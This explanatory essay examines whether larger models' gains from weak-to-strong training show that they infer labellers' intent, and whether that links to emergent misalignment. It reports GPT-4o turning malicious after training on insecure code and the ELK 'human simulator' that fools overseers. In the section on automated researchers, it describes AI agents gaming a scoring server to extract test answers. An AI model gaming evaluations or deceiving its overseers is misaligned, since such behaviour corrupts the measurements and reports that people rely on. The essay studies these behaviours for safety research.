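# Do larger models' gains from weak labels show that they infer intent?

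## Training on imperfect labels, and the argument from it

Weak-to-strong generalization is when a capable machine learning model learns a task from a less capable model's answers, some of them wrong, and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues named the effect and measured it at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They studied it because people train today's AI systems partly by judging the systems' outputs. If a future system writes a million lines of complicated code, human judges will be the less capable teachers and will get some of it wrong.

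One guess about this effect is that the larger model gets past its teacher's errors by inferring what the teacher was trying to convey. If larger models are better at this, they might also be quicker to take flawed training data as a sign of bad intent, and to behave accordingly. Each step sounds reasonable, but it is much less clear that the second follows from the first, and explaining why requires some background on how the training works.

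### Labels, training and size

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of text, and doing that well takes a lot of knowledge about science, code and people. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of a particular task. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the trainer supplies.

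SciQ, one of the datasets that Burns and colleagues used, consists of science questions. They paired each question with a candidate answer, and the correct label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. During fine-tuning, the model outputs a probability that the label is 1. A formula, the loss, measures how far that probability is from the label, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the loss smaller. Because the loss depends only on the label it is given, a wrong label pushes the model toward the wrong answer just as hard as a correct label would push it toward the right one.

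Those internal numbers are the model's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of size. Makers of open models often put the count in the name. Llama 3 8B, for example, has eight billion parameters. OpenAI does not disclose the count for GPT-4 or its smaller relatives, so its researchers instead report pretraining compute, the amount of arithmetic used in pretraining, as a fraction of GPT-4's. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, gives a rough way to convert between the two. Compute grows with the number of parameters times the amount of training text, and developers tend to increase the text in proportion to the parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. A model with a hundred times the compute therefore has about ten times the parameters.

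A larger model has usually also trained on more text, so when behaviour changes with size, the cause may be the extra parameters, the extra text or both.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The experiment needs a task for which the researchers already have correct labels, so that they can withhold those labels and later check the results against them.

1. Researchers split the training data in half and fine-tune a small model on the first half, with correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
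2. The supervisor labels the second half. Its answers are the weak labels, and some of them are wrong.
3. Researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels. It never gets the correct ones.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels. The accuracy of this copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when nothing is wrong with its teaching.
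5. They test all three models on new questions, against the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues ran this with base models spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, which by EleutherAI's rule is about a 3,000-fold range in parameters. They used 22 language datasets, each converted to yes-or-no questions and balanced so that guessing scores 50%, as well as chess puzzles, where the model must name the best move, and data from ChatGPT's training, where it must predict which of two replies a person preferred. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. EleutherAI later found the same effect on 21 language datasets using open models, with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter student. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the set-up as a workhorse of research on imperfect supervision.

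The source of the label errors matters for any claim about intent. The supervisor is a small model that has learned the task as well as it can, and its errors come from questions that are too hard for it, not from deliberate insertion. They therefore follow a pattern, unlike random noise, and a student could in principle learn that pattern along with the task.

The other is what the student brings from pretraining. Burns and colleagues warn that the tasks may have been artificially easy for their students, because the pretraining text probably contained many of them in some form, with human answers. They add that the students may have had little reason to learn what mistakes small models make, whereas future systems will have had a lot of practice predicting what people say. They raised this second concern because it might keep the results from carrying over to human supervisors, but it also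 counts somewhat against the idea that students succeed by understanding their supervisors. A student that cannot predict a small model's mistakes is not well placed to reason about what that model intended.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarise each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

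Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 72%, and the strong ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that did as well as it would have with perfect labels would score 1. One that copied its supervisor, errors included, would score 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score below 0.

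PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, an improvement of one point counts as recovering half the gap, even though it could easily be due to chance.

PGR is also hard to compare across students because each student has its own ceiling. A more capable student has a higher ceiling, so it can be more accurate than a weaker student and still have a lower PGR. This happened in a side experiment on image recognition by Burns and colleagues, in which the supervisor, an old vision model, scored 56.6%. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. A more capable student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of only 0.42. Any claim that larger students recover more of the truth therefore has to specify whether it means accuracy or the share of the gap recovered.

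### Why the gain looks like understanding

A PGR much above zero is odd, because training rewards the student only for agreeing with its supervisor. In the worked case, the student gets 12 more questions right in every hundred than the supervisor does. On yes-or-no questions, it must disagree with the supervisor on at least 12 in every hundred to do that. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero.

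The extra accuracy must come from something other than the labels, and the natural candidate is pretraining. Burns and colleagues propose that the larger model already represents the task internally, so the weak labels only have to draw out that knowledge. EleutherAI gives a similar explanation in Bayesian terms. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb than for the truth, because those rules generated them. But the larger model starts out strongly favoring the truth, and a limited number of labels may not be enough to overturn that.

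Neither account mentions what the supervisor wanted, but the word "intent" appeared from the start. In its announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI said the critical question was whether the strong model would follow the weak supervisor's "underlying intent". Burns and colleagues wrote that they wanted the student to learn the supervisor's intent without copying its mistakes.

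The method adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. The term contains no description of the supervisor, its aims or its weaknesses. So "intent" here seems to mean little more than the task the labels are about, and a student could identify that task without representing a supervisor at all.

### The argument

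The other half of the guess comes from separate experiments on emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the original case, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with deliberate security holes, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect vanished in a control run where the training data still contained insecure code but the user had asked for it for an innocent reason, such as teaching a class about security.

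That control leads many people to suspect that the apparent intent behind the data matters, and it makes the comparison with weak labels tempting. The full argument has four premises.

1. Larger students recover more of the truth from weak labels.
2. They do so by inferring what the labels mean.
3. Models can read flawed training data as a sign of bad intent, and behave accordingly.
4. The capacity at work in (2) is also the one at work in (3).

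If all four hold, larger models have more of the capacity, and so larger models should show more of the behaviour in (3).

No one appears to have published this whole argument, so it is best treated as a hypothesis that combines claims different people have made separately. Betley and colleagues come closest. In the supplement to their *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they report that emergent misalignment is stronger in larger and more capable models. They think the best current explanation is that models infer a malicious intention behind the data, and they remark that such reasoning would be extremely surprising in weak models. This covers premise 3 and the conclusion, but they do not argue from weak labels. An Alignment Forum post, *Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, conjectures more generally that the perceived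 intent behind training data shapes how a model generalizes, for good or ill, and that more sophisticated models can form more advanced theories about that intent. It does not rely on weak-to-strong results either. Burns and colleagues wrote before anyone had described emergent misalignment.

The parts of the argument are not equally strong. Premise 1 can be tested by measurement, but it needs a qualification because Burns and colleagues found that PGR rose with student size on the language datasets and fell with it on chess.

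Premise 2 is only one possible explanation of the gain. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its teacher even in ridge regression, a standard method that fits a weighted sum to data and does not infer what anyone meant. A student outperforming its teacher is therefore poor evidence of inference by itself, though this result doesn't rule out inference in large language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers another possible explanation, which is that the student and supervisor have different knowledge and the trained student ends up with some of both.

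The benign-purpose control supports premise 3, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that the effect is a predictable consequence of the training data and differs fundamentally from a change of persona.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least direct support. Much of the premise's appeal comes from using one phrase, "intent inference", for several abilities. A student might work out which task or property the labels are about (concept inference). It might work out what the labeller believes, aims at and tends to get wrong (labeller modelling). Or it might work out what kind of agent would produce such data, and take on that agent's traits (character inference). Concept inference alone could explain weak-to-strong results, while emergent misalignment, if it involves inference at all, looks like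 character inference. A model could be excellent at recognising that some labels are about scientific accuracy and still have no tendency to become malicious when trained on bad advice.

The training data differ as well. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained the student only on yes-or-no judgements from a small model, whose errors were unintentional. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 full replies in the voice of an assistant, which they had asked a model to get wrong. Full replies contain far more information from which to infer a character than yes-or-no judgements do.

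The conclusion could also be true even if the argument for it fails. Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment generally increased with pretraining compute in models of the GPT-4o family, once the models were large enough to answer coherently. They tentatively suggested that larger models need less data to generalize a learned behaviour, which doesn't require inferring intent. Both this explanation and intent inference therefore predict that emergent misalignment changes with model size. To distinguish them, researchers would need to compare models of similar size and check whether those that recover more of the truth from weak labels are also the ones that become misaligned when trained on flawed data.

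## What student size does to the recovery of truth

Most of the evidence for premise 1, that larger students recover more of the truth from weak labels, comes from experiments by Burns and colleagues on language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences between chatbot replies. They varied the sizes of the student and the supervisor separately, so we can compare students of different sizes trained on labels from the same supervisor. The effect of student size differs across the three settings.

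### Language tasks

The premise seems most plausible on the language tasks. The weak labels were probabilities, such as a 0.7 chance that an answer is right, and students trained on them for at most two passes. Training stopped early if the student's agreement with the supervisor on a separate set of questions stopped improving.

Across the 22 datasets, the median PGR rose with both student size and supervisor size. Even with far weaker supervisors, students recovered more than 20% of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student recovered about a quarter.

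Larger students had an advantage before fine-tuning, though. On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues also tested models without any fine-tuning, by describing the task in a prompt or by adding five examples with correct answers. Most sizes did badly, but with five examples the largest models came close to fine-tuned ones on many tasks. When the five examples had weak labels instead, the largest students still did about as well as they did after full fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better. A model can learn almost nothing about a labeller's habits from five labels, some of them wrong, but they can be enough for it to recognize which task to do if it already knows how to do it.

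### Chess puzzles

On chess, PGR for any given supervisor fell as the student got larger. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it label another 50,000 for the student, and tested on 5,000 more. Each weak label was the single move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability. With the smallest supervisors, PGR was close to zero and accuracy hardly changed with student size. Students only slightly larger than a good supervisor could recover more than 40% of the gap. The bend in the accuracy curves may mean that the largest students were getting worse in absolute terms.

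The larger students already had chess knowledge. Their pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, and among models without puzzle training, larger ones did better on the puzzles. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than a model of the same size without puzzle training, so the weak labels had reduced their performance.

In bootstrapping, the supervisor teaches a slightly larger model, which labels new puzzles for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. With two intermediate models, PGR improved, especially for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size. So the fall in PGR seems to come from the wide gap between supervisor and student, and large students can still learn chess from imperfect labels.

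It is unclear why chess differs from the language tasks. The training recipe could be part of the reason. Chess students made five passes through the weak labels with no early stopping, which gave them more opportunity to learn the supervisor's mistakes. This is a guess, because Burns and colleagues did not run the two settings with the same recipe.

### Human preferences

Reward models predict which reply a person prefers, and companies use them to train chatbots. After one pass through the weak labels, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. As students grew larger relative to their supervisors, the share recovered rose only slightly or stayed roughly constant.

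Burns and colleagues raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points by first training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without labels showing which replies people preferred. Also stopping training at the best moment brought the total to between 30% and 40%, but this isn't a usable method because finding that moment requires the correct labels.

This result is some evidence against the idea that students succeed by inferring intent. Of the three tasks, predicting preferences is the closest to working out what people want, yet students gained least on it. The evidence isn't decisive, because pretrained models may represent "the reply people prefer" less clearly than "the correct answer to a science question".

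### How a moving ceiling distorts PGR

Because each student has its own strong ceiling, PGR can fall with size even when accuracy doesn't. In the earlier worked case, a student scored 72% with a 60% supervisor and an 80% ceiling, so its PGR was 0.6. Suppose a larger student with the same supervisor also scores 72%, but would have scored 90% with correct labels. It has recovered 12 of 30 points, so its PGR is 0.4. It would need to score 78% to match the smaller student's PGR.

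Rearranging the definition shows which results are safe to interpret:

student = supervisor + PGR × (strong ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor stays fixed while PGR and the ceiling both rise, the student's accuracy must rise too. The language results are therefore fairly solid, since larger students recovered a bigger share of what was usually a bigger gap. A falling PGR is more ambiguous, because accuracy could be rising, flat or falling. With the smallest chess supervisors, larger students solved about as many puzzles as smaller ones but fell further short of their ceilings.

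Neither measure is quite the right test of premise 1. Accuracy can go up just because a larger model knows more, regardless of how it interprets the labels. PGR corrects for that knowledge, but a high PGR is probably harder for larger students to reach, because the questions that only a large model can answer are likely to be ones where a small supervisor's labels are especially bad.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

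A more direct approach is to check how often the student repeats its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a student agreed only when the supervisor was right, agreement could not exceed that accuracy, so students of every size were copying some mistakes.

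Larger students copied fewer of the errors in the weak labels. This surprised the researchers, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, errors included. Agreement with the weak labels also fell with student size on the chess and preference tasks.

On yes-or-no questions, a student that disagrees with a wrong supervisor is automatically right. Larger students' disagreement with their supervisors' errors therefore mostly restates the accuracy result, rather than giving separate evidence that they recognize those errors. Chess allows many possible moves, so a student can reject its supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move. In chess, larger students agreed less with their supervisors without recovering more of the performance gap.

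How much a student copies also depends on how easy the errors are to predict. In one test, Burns and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of SciQ questions. The supervisor used only some of the features in that representation and the student used more, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to get the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn.

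They also made the supervisor trivial to imitate for full language models, by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002 because the student copied the stated opinion. This shows that the usual gain depends on the supervisor's errors being hard to reproduce. It doesn't show that the student was unable to tell the supervisor's opinion from the truth, since training rewarded copying.

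### What happens during training

Students also pick up more of their supervisor's errors as training goes on. When the gap between student and supervisor is small, accuracy measured against the correct answers usually climbs throughout training, but when the gap is large, it often rises at first and then drops well before the student has finished its first pass through the data. The student is learning the supervisor's general pattern of mistakes. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises particular examples it has seen repeatedly, because the student hasn't yet seen any example twice.

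To measure the harm from training too long, Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to find the best stopping point. On the language tasks, stopping there raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping based on the weak labels. On preferences, the improvement was about 5 points.

For a fixed supervisor, a larger student means a larger gap between the two, so the students that could gain most from weak labels are also those that overfitting hurts most. The size trend must therefore depend partly on how much training the student gets. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) supports this at a much larger scale, with models that learn to predict text from another model's outputs, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (word fragments). Students outperformed weaker teachers only when data was limited. With enough data, their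 performance fell back to the teacher's level. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies the same pattern theoretically and finds that the amount of weakly labelled data still matters when the student is strictly more capable than its teacher.

### The confidence loss

The auxiliary confidence loss is a change to training that makes it easier for the student to disagree with its supervisor. Burns and colleagues define it as:

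L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here x is the question, f(x) is the student's current probability that the label is 1, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, which serves as the weak label. CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. The first term is the ordinary loss for training on weak labels.

The second term replaces the supervisor's label with f̂_t(x), the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. The threshold adjusts in each batch so that half of the examples round to 1, which suits datasets with equal numbers of both labels. The second term's weight, α, rises from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

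Together, the two terms amount to training on a blend of the supervisor's label and the student's rounded guess. Suppose the supervisor assigns an answer a 0.3 probability of being right and the student assigns it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the student down toward 0.3. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student still moves down, but less. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, so the student moves up slightly, further from the supervisor's label.

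On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student, but it did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It reduced overfitting, and it reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's answers.

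The jump to 80% is impressive but poor evidence for premise 1. The largest students had a higher α than the others, so the comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of α. The method also works by giving the supervisor's labels less weight relative to the student's existing predictions. This should help when those predictions are usually right, but a student that starts out confidently wrong could become more confident in its errors.

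### Replications on open models

EleutherAI's 2024 replication shows that the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models, but it used only one pair of models, so it can't show a size trend. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 informative datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is roughly as expected, since the loss also had little effect on OpenAI's models of similar size. Having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy did not consistently help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* covers 12 pairs on 15 tasks, but all of its students have between seven and nine billion parameters, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of size.

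*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) provides a more useful comparison. It mainly proposes a way to combine several weak supervisors, but it also reports ordinary weak-to-strong training for Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives its results for a 410-million-parameter supervisor on ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and Quartz (questions about how one quantity affects another). The PGR values are calculated from the average accuracies.

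| Dataset | Student size | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 31.0% | 0.34 |
| ARC | 1.4B | 27.8% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 0.49 |
| ARC | 2.8B | 28.0% | 31.2% | 35.9% | 0.40 |
| Quartz | 1B | 59.3% | 56.2% | 63.4% | −0.75 |
| Quartz | 1.4B | 59.7% | 56.3% | 68.8% | −0.36 |
| Quartz | 2.8B | 58.3% | 55.7% | 73.4% | −0.17 |

On ARC, larger students were more accurate, but their PGR had no clear trend. On Quartz, students of all three sizes scored about 56%, below their supervisor, while the ceiling rose by ten points. PGR appears to improve steadily with size there because a higher ceiling widens the gap from the supervisor, so the students' shortfall becomes a smaller share of that gap.

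The ARC trend may also have little to do with the labels. Student accuracy still rose from 27% at 410 million parameters to 31% at 2.8 billion when the supervisor was a 70-million-parameter model that scored about 25%, which is chance on four-option questions. Labels that poor can't have contained much information about which answers were right. The larger students probably did better because they had already learned more science.

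*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) reports a clearer improvement with size. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, a fixed GPT-2 supervisor trained three larger versions of GPT-2, and a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained students with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger students had a lower loss on the correct labels. The paper's theory, which covers a simplified case, predicts that the gain over the supervisor levels off as the student grows.

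Results from other kinds of training are more mixed. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) studies training on preferences and reports larger gains when a 3-billion-parameter model supervises a 7-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model supervises a 3-billion one. It presents this as a benefit of larger students, but the supervisor is also larger in the first pair. It also finds that gains shrink when the gap between the two models is wide, which is closer to the chess result.

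*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) applies the idea to pretraining, with 50 billion tokens for each model. Smaller teachers could improve a student's accuracy on later tasks and its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of text. But on text like the training data, larger students struggled, and every smaller teacher made the eight-billion-parameter student worse. Whether a weak teacher helps a given student can therefore depend on what the researchers measure.

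### AI agents looking for better methods

The most striking recent PGR figures come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), which gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer.

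Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

Their best methods relied heavily on what the student had already learned. One, with a PGR of 0.93, used no correct labels to search the student's internal representations for a direction that behaved like a judgement of which reply was better. It then gave more weight to training examples where this judgement matched the weak label. It also favoured students whose predictions stayed the same when the two replies swapped places.

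Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each example, using signals such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the larger model agreed. It combined this estimate with the larger model's prediction to correct the labels, then trained the student on them. The agents wrote this explicit model of the supervisor's errors into the training procedure, so the student only had to learn from the corrected labels.

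Some of the improvement may be specific to the test. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best. They also worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new datasets. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on coding, where the student's untrained predictions were much weaker.

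When they tried the error-estimating method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out the larger model's own preferences, and they warn that ideas found on small models might not work on large ones. The main experiment used only one pair of models, so it doesn't directly test the effect of student size. But changing the method raised PGR for the same two models from 0.23 to 0.97, a bigger difference than Burns and colleagues found between most student sizes. PGR therefore can't measure how well a student infers what its labels mean unless the training method is held fixed.

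### Where the size trend holds

Premise 1 holds best for yes-or-no language tasks that large models already know well from pretraining, when the number of weak labels is limited. In that setting, larger students are more accurate and also recover a larger share of the performance gap (PGR). The broadest evidence still comes from a single family of unreleased OpenAI models. Later comparisons on open models are smaller, and they provide better evidence that accuracy rises with student size than that PGR does.

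Larger students do not always gain more from weak labels. PGR clearly does not rise with student size in chess, preferences show little trend, and large amounts of weakly labelled data can remove the student's advantage. It would be odd for a general talent for working out what labels mean to help so much with science questions and so little with chess moves or human preferences. A task-specific cause, such as how readily the student can use what it already knows, fits the pattern better.

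## What a model can take a label to mean

"Intent inference" covers three abilities: concept inference, labeller modelling and character inference. They are easiest to tell apart using a single mislabelled example. Suppose a science question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the candidate answer is oxygen. The correct answer is carbon dioxide, but the weak supervisor labels oxygen 1, meaning right.

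### One wrong label, read three ways

In concept inference, the student treats the label as evidence about what the task is. The labels might record whether an answer is correct, on topic, or scientific-sounding. Oxygen is on topic and sounds scientific, so this label is slight evidence that the task is not correctness. But if most of the other labels fit correctness, the student can infer that task, treat this label as noise, and answer new questions from its own knowledge without considering who produced the labels.

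In labeller modelling, the student treats the same label as evidence about the supervisor. Oxygen is associated with photosynthesis because plants release it, so perhaps the supervisor accepts any answer closely associated with the question. A student that inferred this could predict that the supervisor will also accept "the Moon" as the answer to what the Earth orbits.

A labeller's motives matter here as well as its competence. Psychologists use "epistemic vigilance" to mean people's capacity to monitor both the reliability and the motives of their informants. *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies this capacity in AI agents, notes that people are good at tracking an informant's past accuracy and develop this skill early in childhood. People have to judge motive separately from reliability, because a careless friend and a swindler can give the same wrong answer.

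In character inference, the student treats the label as evidence about what kind of agent would give it, and then becomes more like that agent. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state the idea most clearly in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. For a training example with input x and output y, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" They predict that training on the example makes the Assistant more like that character. Someone who says that plants take in oxygen might be ignorant, careless, joking or lying, and each possibility suggests very different behavior elsewhere.

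A model can therefore learn how a bad labeller behaves without becoming one, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anybody. This distinction is harder to draw when a model trains on full conversations, because the flawed replies are in the Assistant's own voice. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that their account doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be, or whether that character fully explains the model's behaviour.

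### How a better model of the labeller can preserve errors

A student that understands its labeller could learn to reproduce the labeller's mistakes instead of seeing through them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show after each possible action. To predict accurately, the system has to keep track of what is really happening, including whether a thief has tampered with the camera. Its designers then train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using human answers as the labels.

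This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the system represents about the room into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image of it, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

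Both reporters can fit the training data perfectly when every human label is correct, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. If people make systematic mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it also predicts the mistaken labels.

The same reasoning applies to weak labels, with the supervisor in place of the human. In the photosynthesis example, the loss favours a student that simulates its supervisor and outputs 1 over one that reports the truth and outputs 0. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a student for using its knowledge of the labeller to reproduce mistakes, never to correct them. If larger students were better at modelling the labeller, they could copy its errors more faithfully.

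Christiano and colleagues give a further reason why training might favour the human simulator as models grow. The direct translator only has to look up what the system already represents, but to do this it must match human concepts to the system's own, and that may become more complicated as the system grows. If the system represented the room atom by atom, for instance, the translator would need a way to recognise a diamond in a list of atoms. The human simulator only needs a model of how people think, and that model stays the same size as the system grows. A system that predicts human behaviour well may already contain such a model, which the reporter could reuse.

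It is hard to design training that rules out the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers change with the system's internal state. A human simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

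These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They also have very accurate labels in mind. If a truthful reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, they think it can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Weak labels are wrong far more often than that, yet Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors. So those students behaved more like direct translators and were not simply getting better at simulating their supervisors, although the training was brief and they may have known little about how small models go wrong. Labeller modelling therefore doesn't easily explain the gain from weak labels, at least under ordinary training.

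### The Bayesian picture

All three kinds of inference have the same basic form. The model infers from a text what hidden causes are likely to have produced it, then uses them to predict what comes next. The three kinds differ only in the hidden cause, which can be a task, a labeller or a character.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed this idea for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 continues with "Polish". In their theory, a hidden concept governs each pretraining document, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A model has to infer the concept to predict the document well, and it can do the same with a prompt:

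p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by that concept's probability given the prompt. As examples accumulate, the weight moves to the concept that fits them best. Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions become as good as possible when concepts are distinguishable, meaning that each example provides enough information to separate the right concept from the others even though the prompt oddly strings unrelated examples together.

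They also prove that when concepts are harder to distinguish, the error shrinks as examples get longer, because the inputs are informative as well as the answers. A wrongly labelled example can therefore still help a model identify the task. For example, a model can learn from a mislabelled photosynthesis question that the task involves science questions.

To test the theory, they trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the in-context learning accuracy of transformers, the standard design for language models, rose from 67% with 4 layers to 85% with 12 and 89% with 16. The 12-layer and 16-layer models predicted ordinary text about equally well, so the last improvement doesn't seem to come from better general prediction. This is some of the most direct support for the idea that larger models are better at inferring concepts. But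 an older type of network with 28 million parameters reached 96%, beating a transformer with 115 million. In-context learning failed when the prompts used concepts that had not appeared in pretraining.

Similarly, Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these representations then influence what the models write.

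Andreas's simplest demonstration uses an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without indicating which type of author wrote each article. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole did not represent one consistent set of beliefs, but it could continue an article in the manner of whichever type of author seemed to have started it.

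Andreas also discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard prompt, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones. One natural explanation is that larger models are better at predicting what people usually write, including popular misconceptions. If so, better modelling led to more faithful copying, as with the human simulator.

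The models could do better when the prompt described a different author. An introduction attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained facts about the test questions. Andreas stresses, however, that such experiments show models representing limited aspects of belief and desire that are useful for particular tasks, not a general ability to represent them.

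Researchers disagree about whether language models do Bayesian inference. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which says that a learner's predictions should not drift in a predictable direction as it sees more data of the kind it expects. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information.

The Bayesian formula can still predict behaviour well. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers from a particular persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They modelled the result with Bayes' rule in its logarithmic form:

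log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how strongly the model favours the persona before seeing any examples. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the examples are if the persona is right than if it is wrong. The model's behaviour changed slowly at first, then switched quickly to the persona and levelled off, as the formula predicts. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. But Bigelow and colleagues had to let each new example count for less than the one before.

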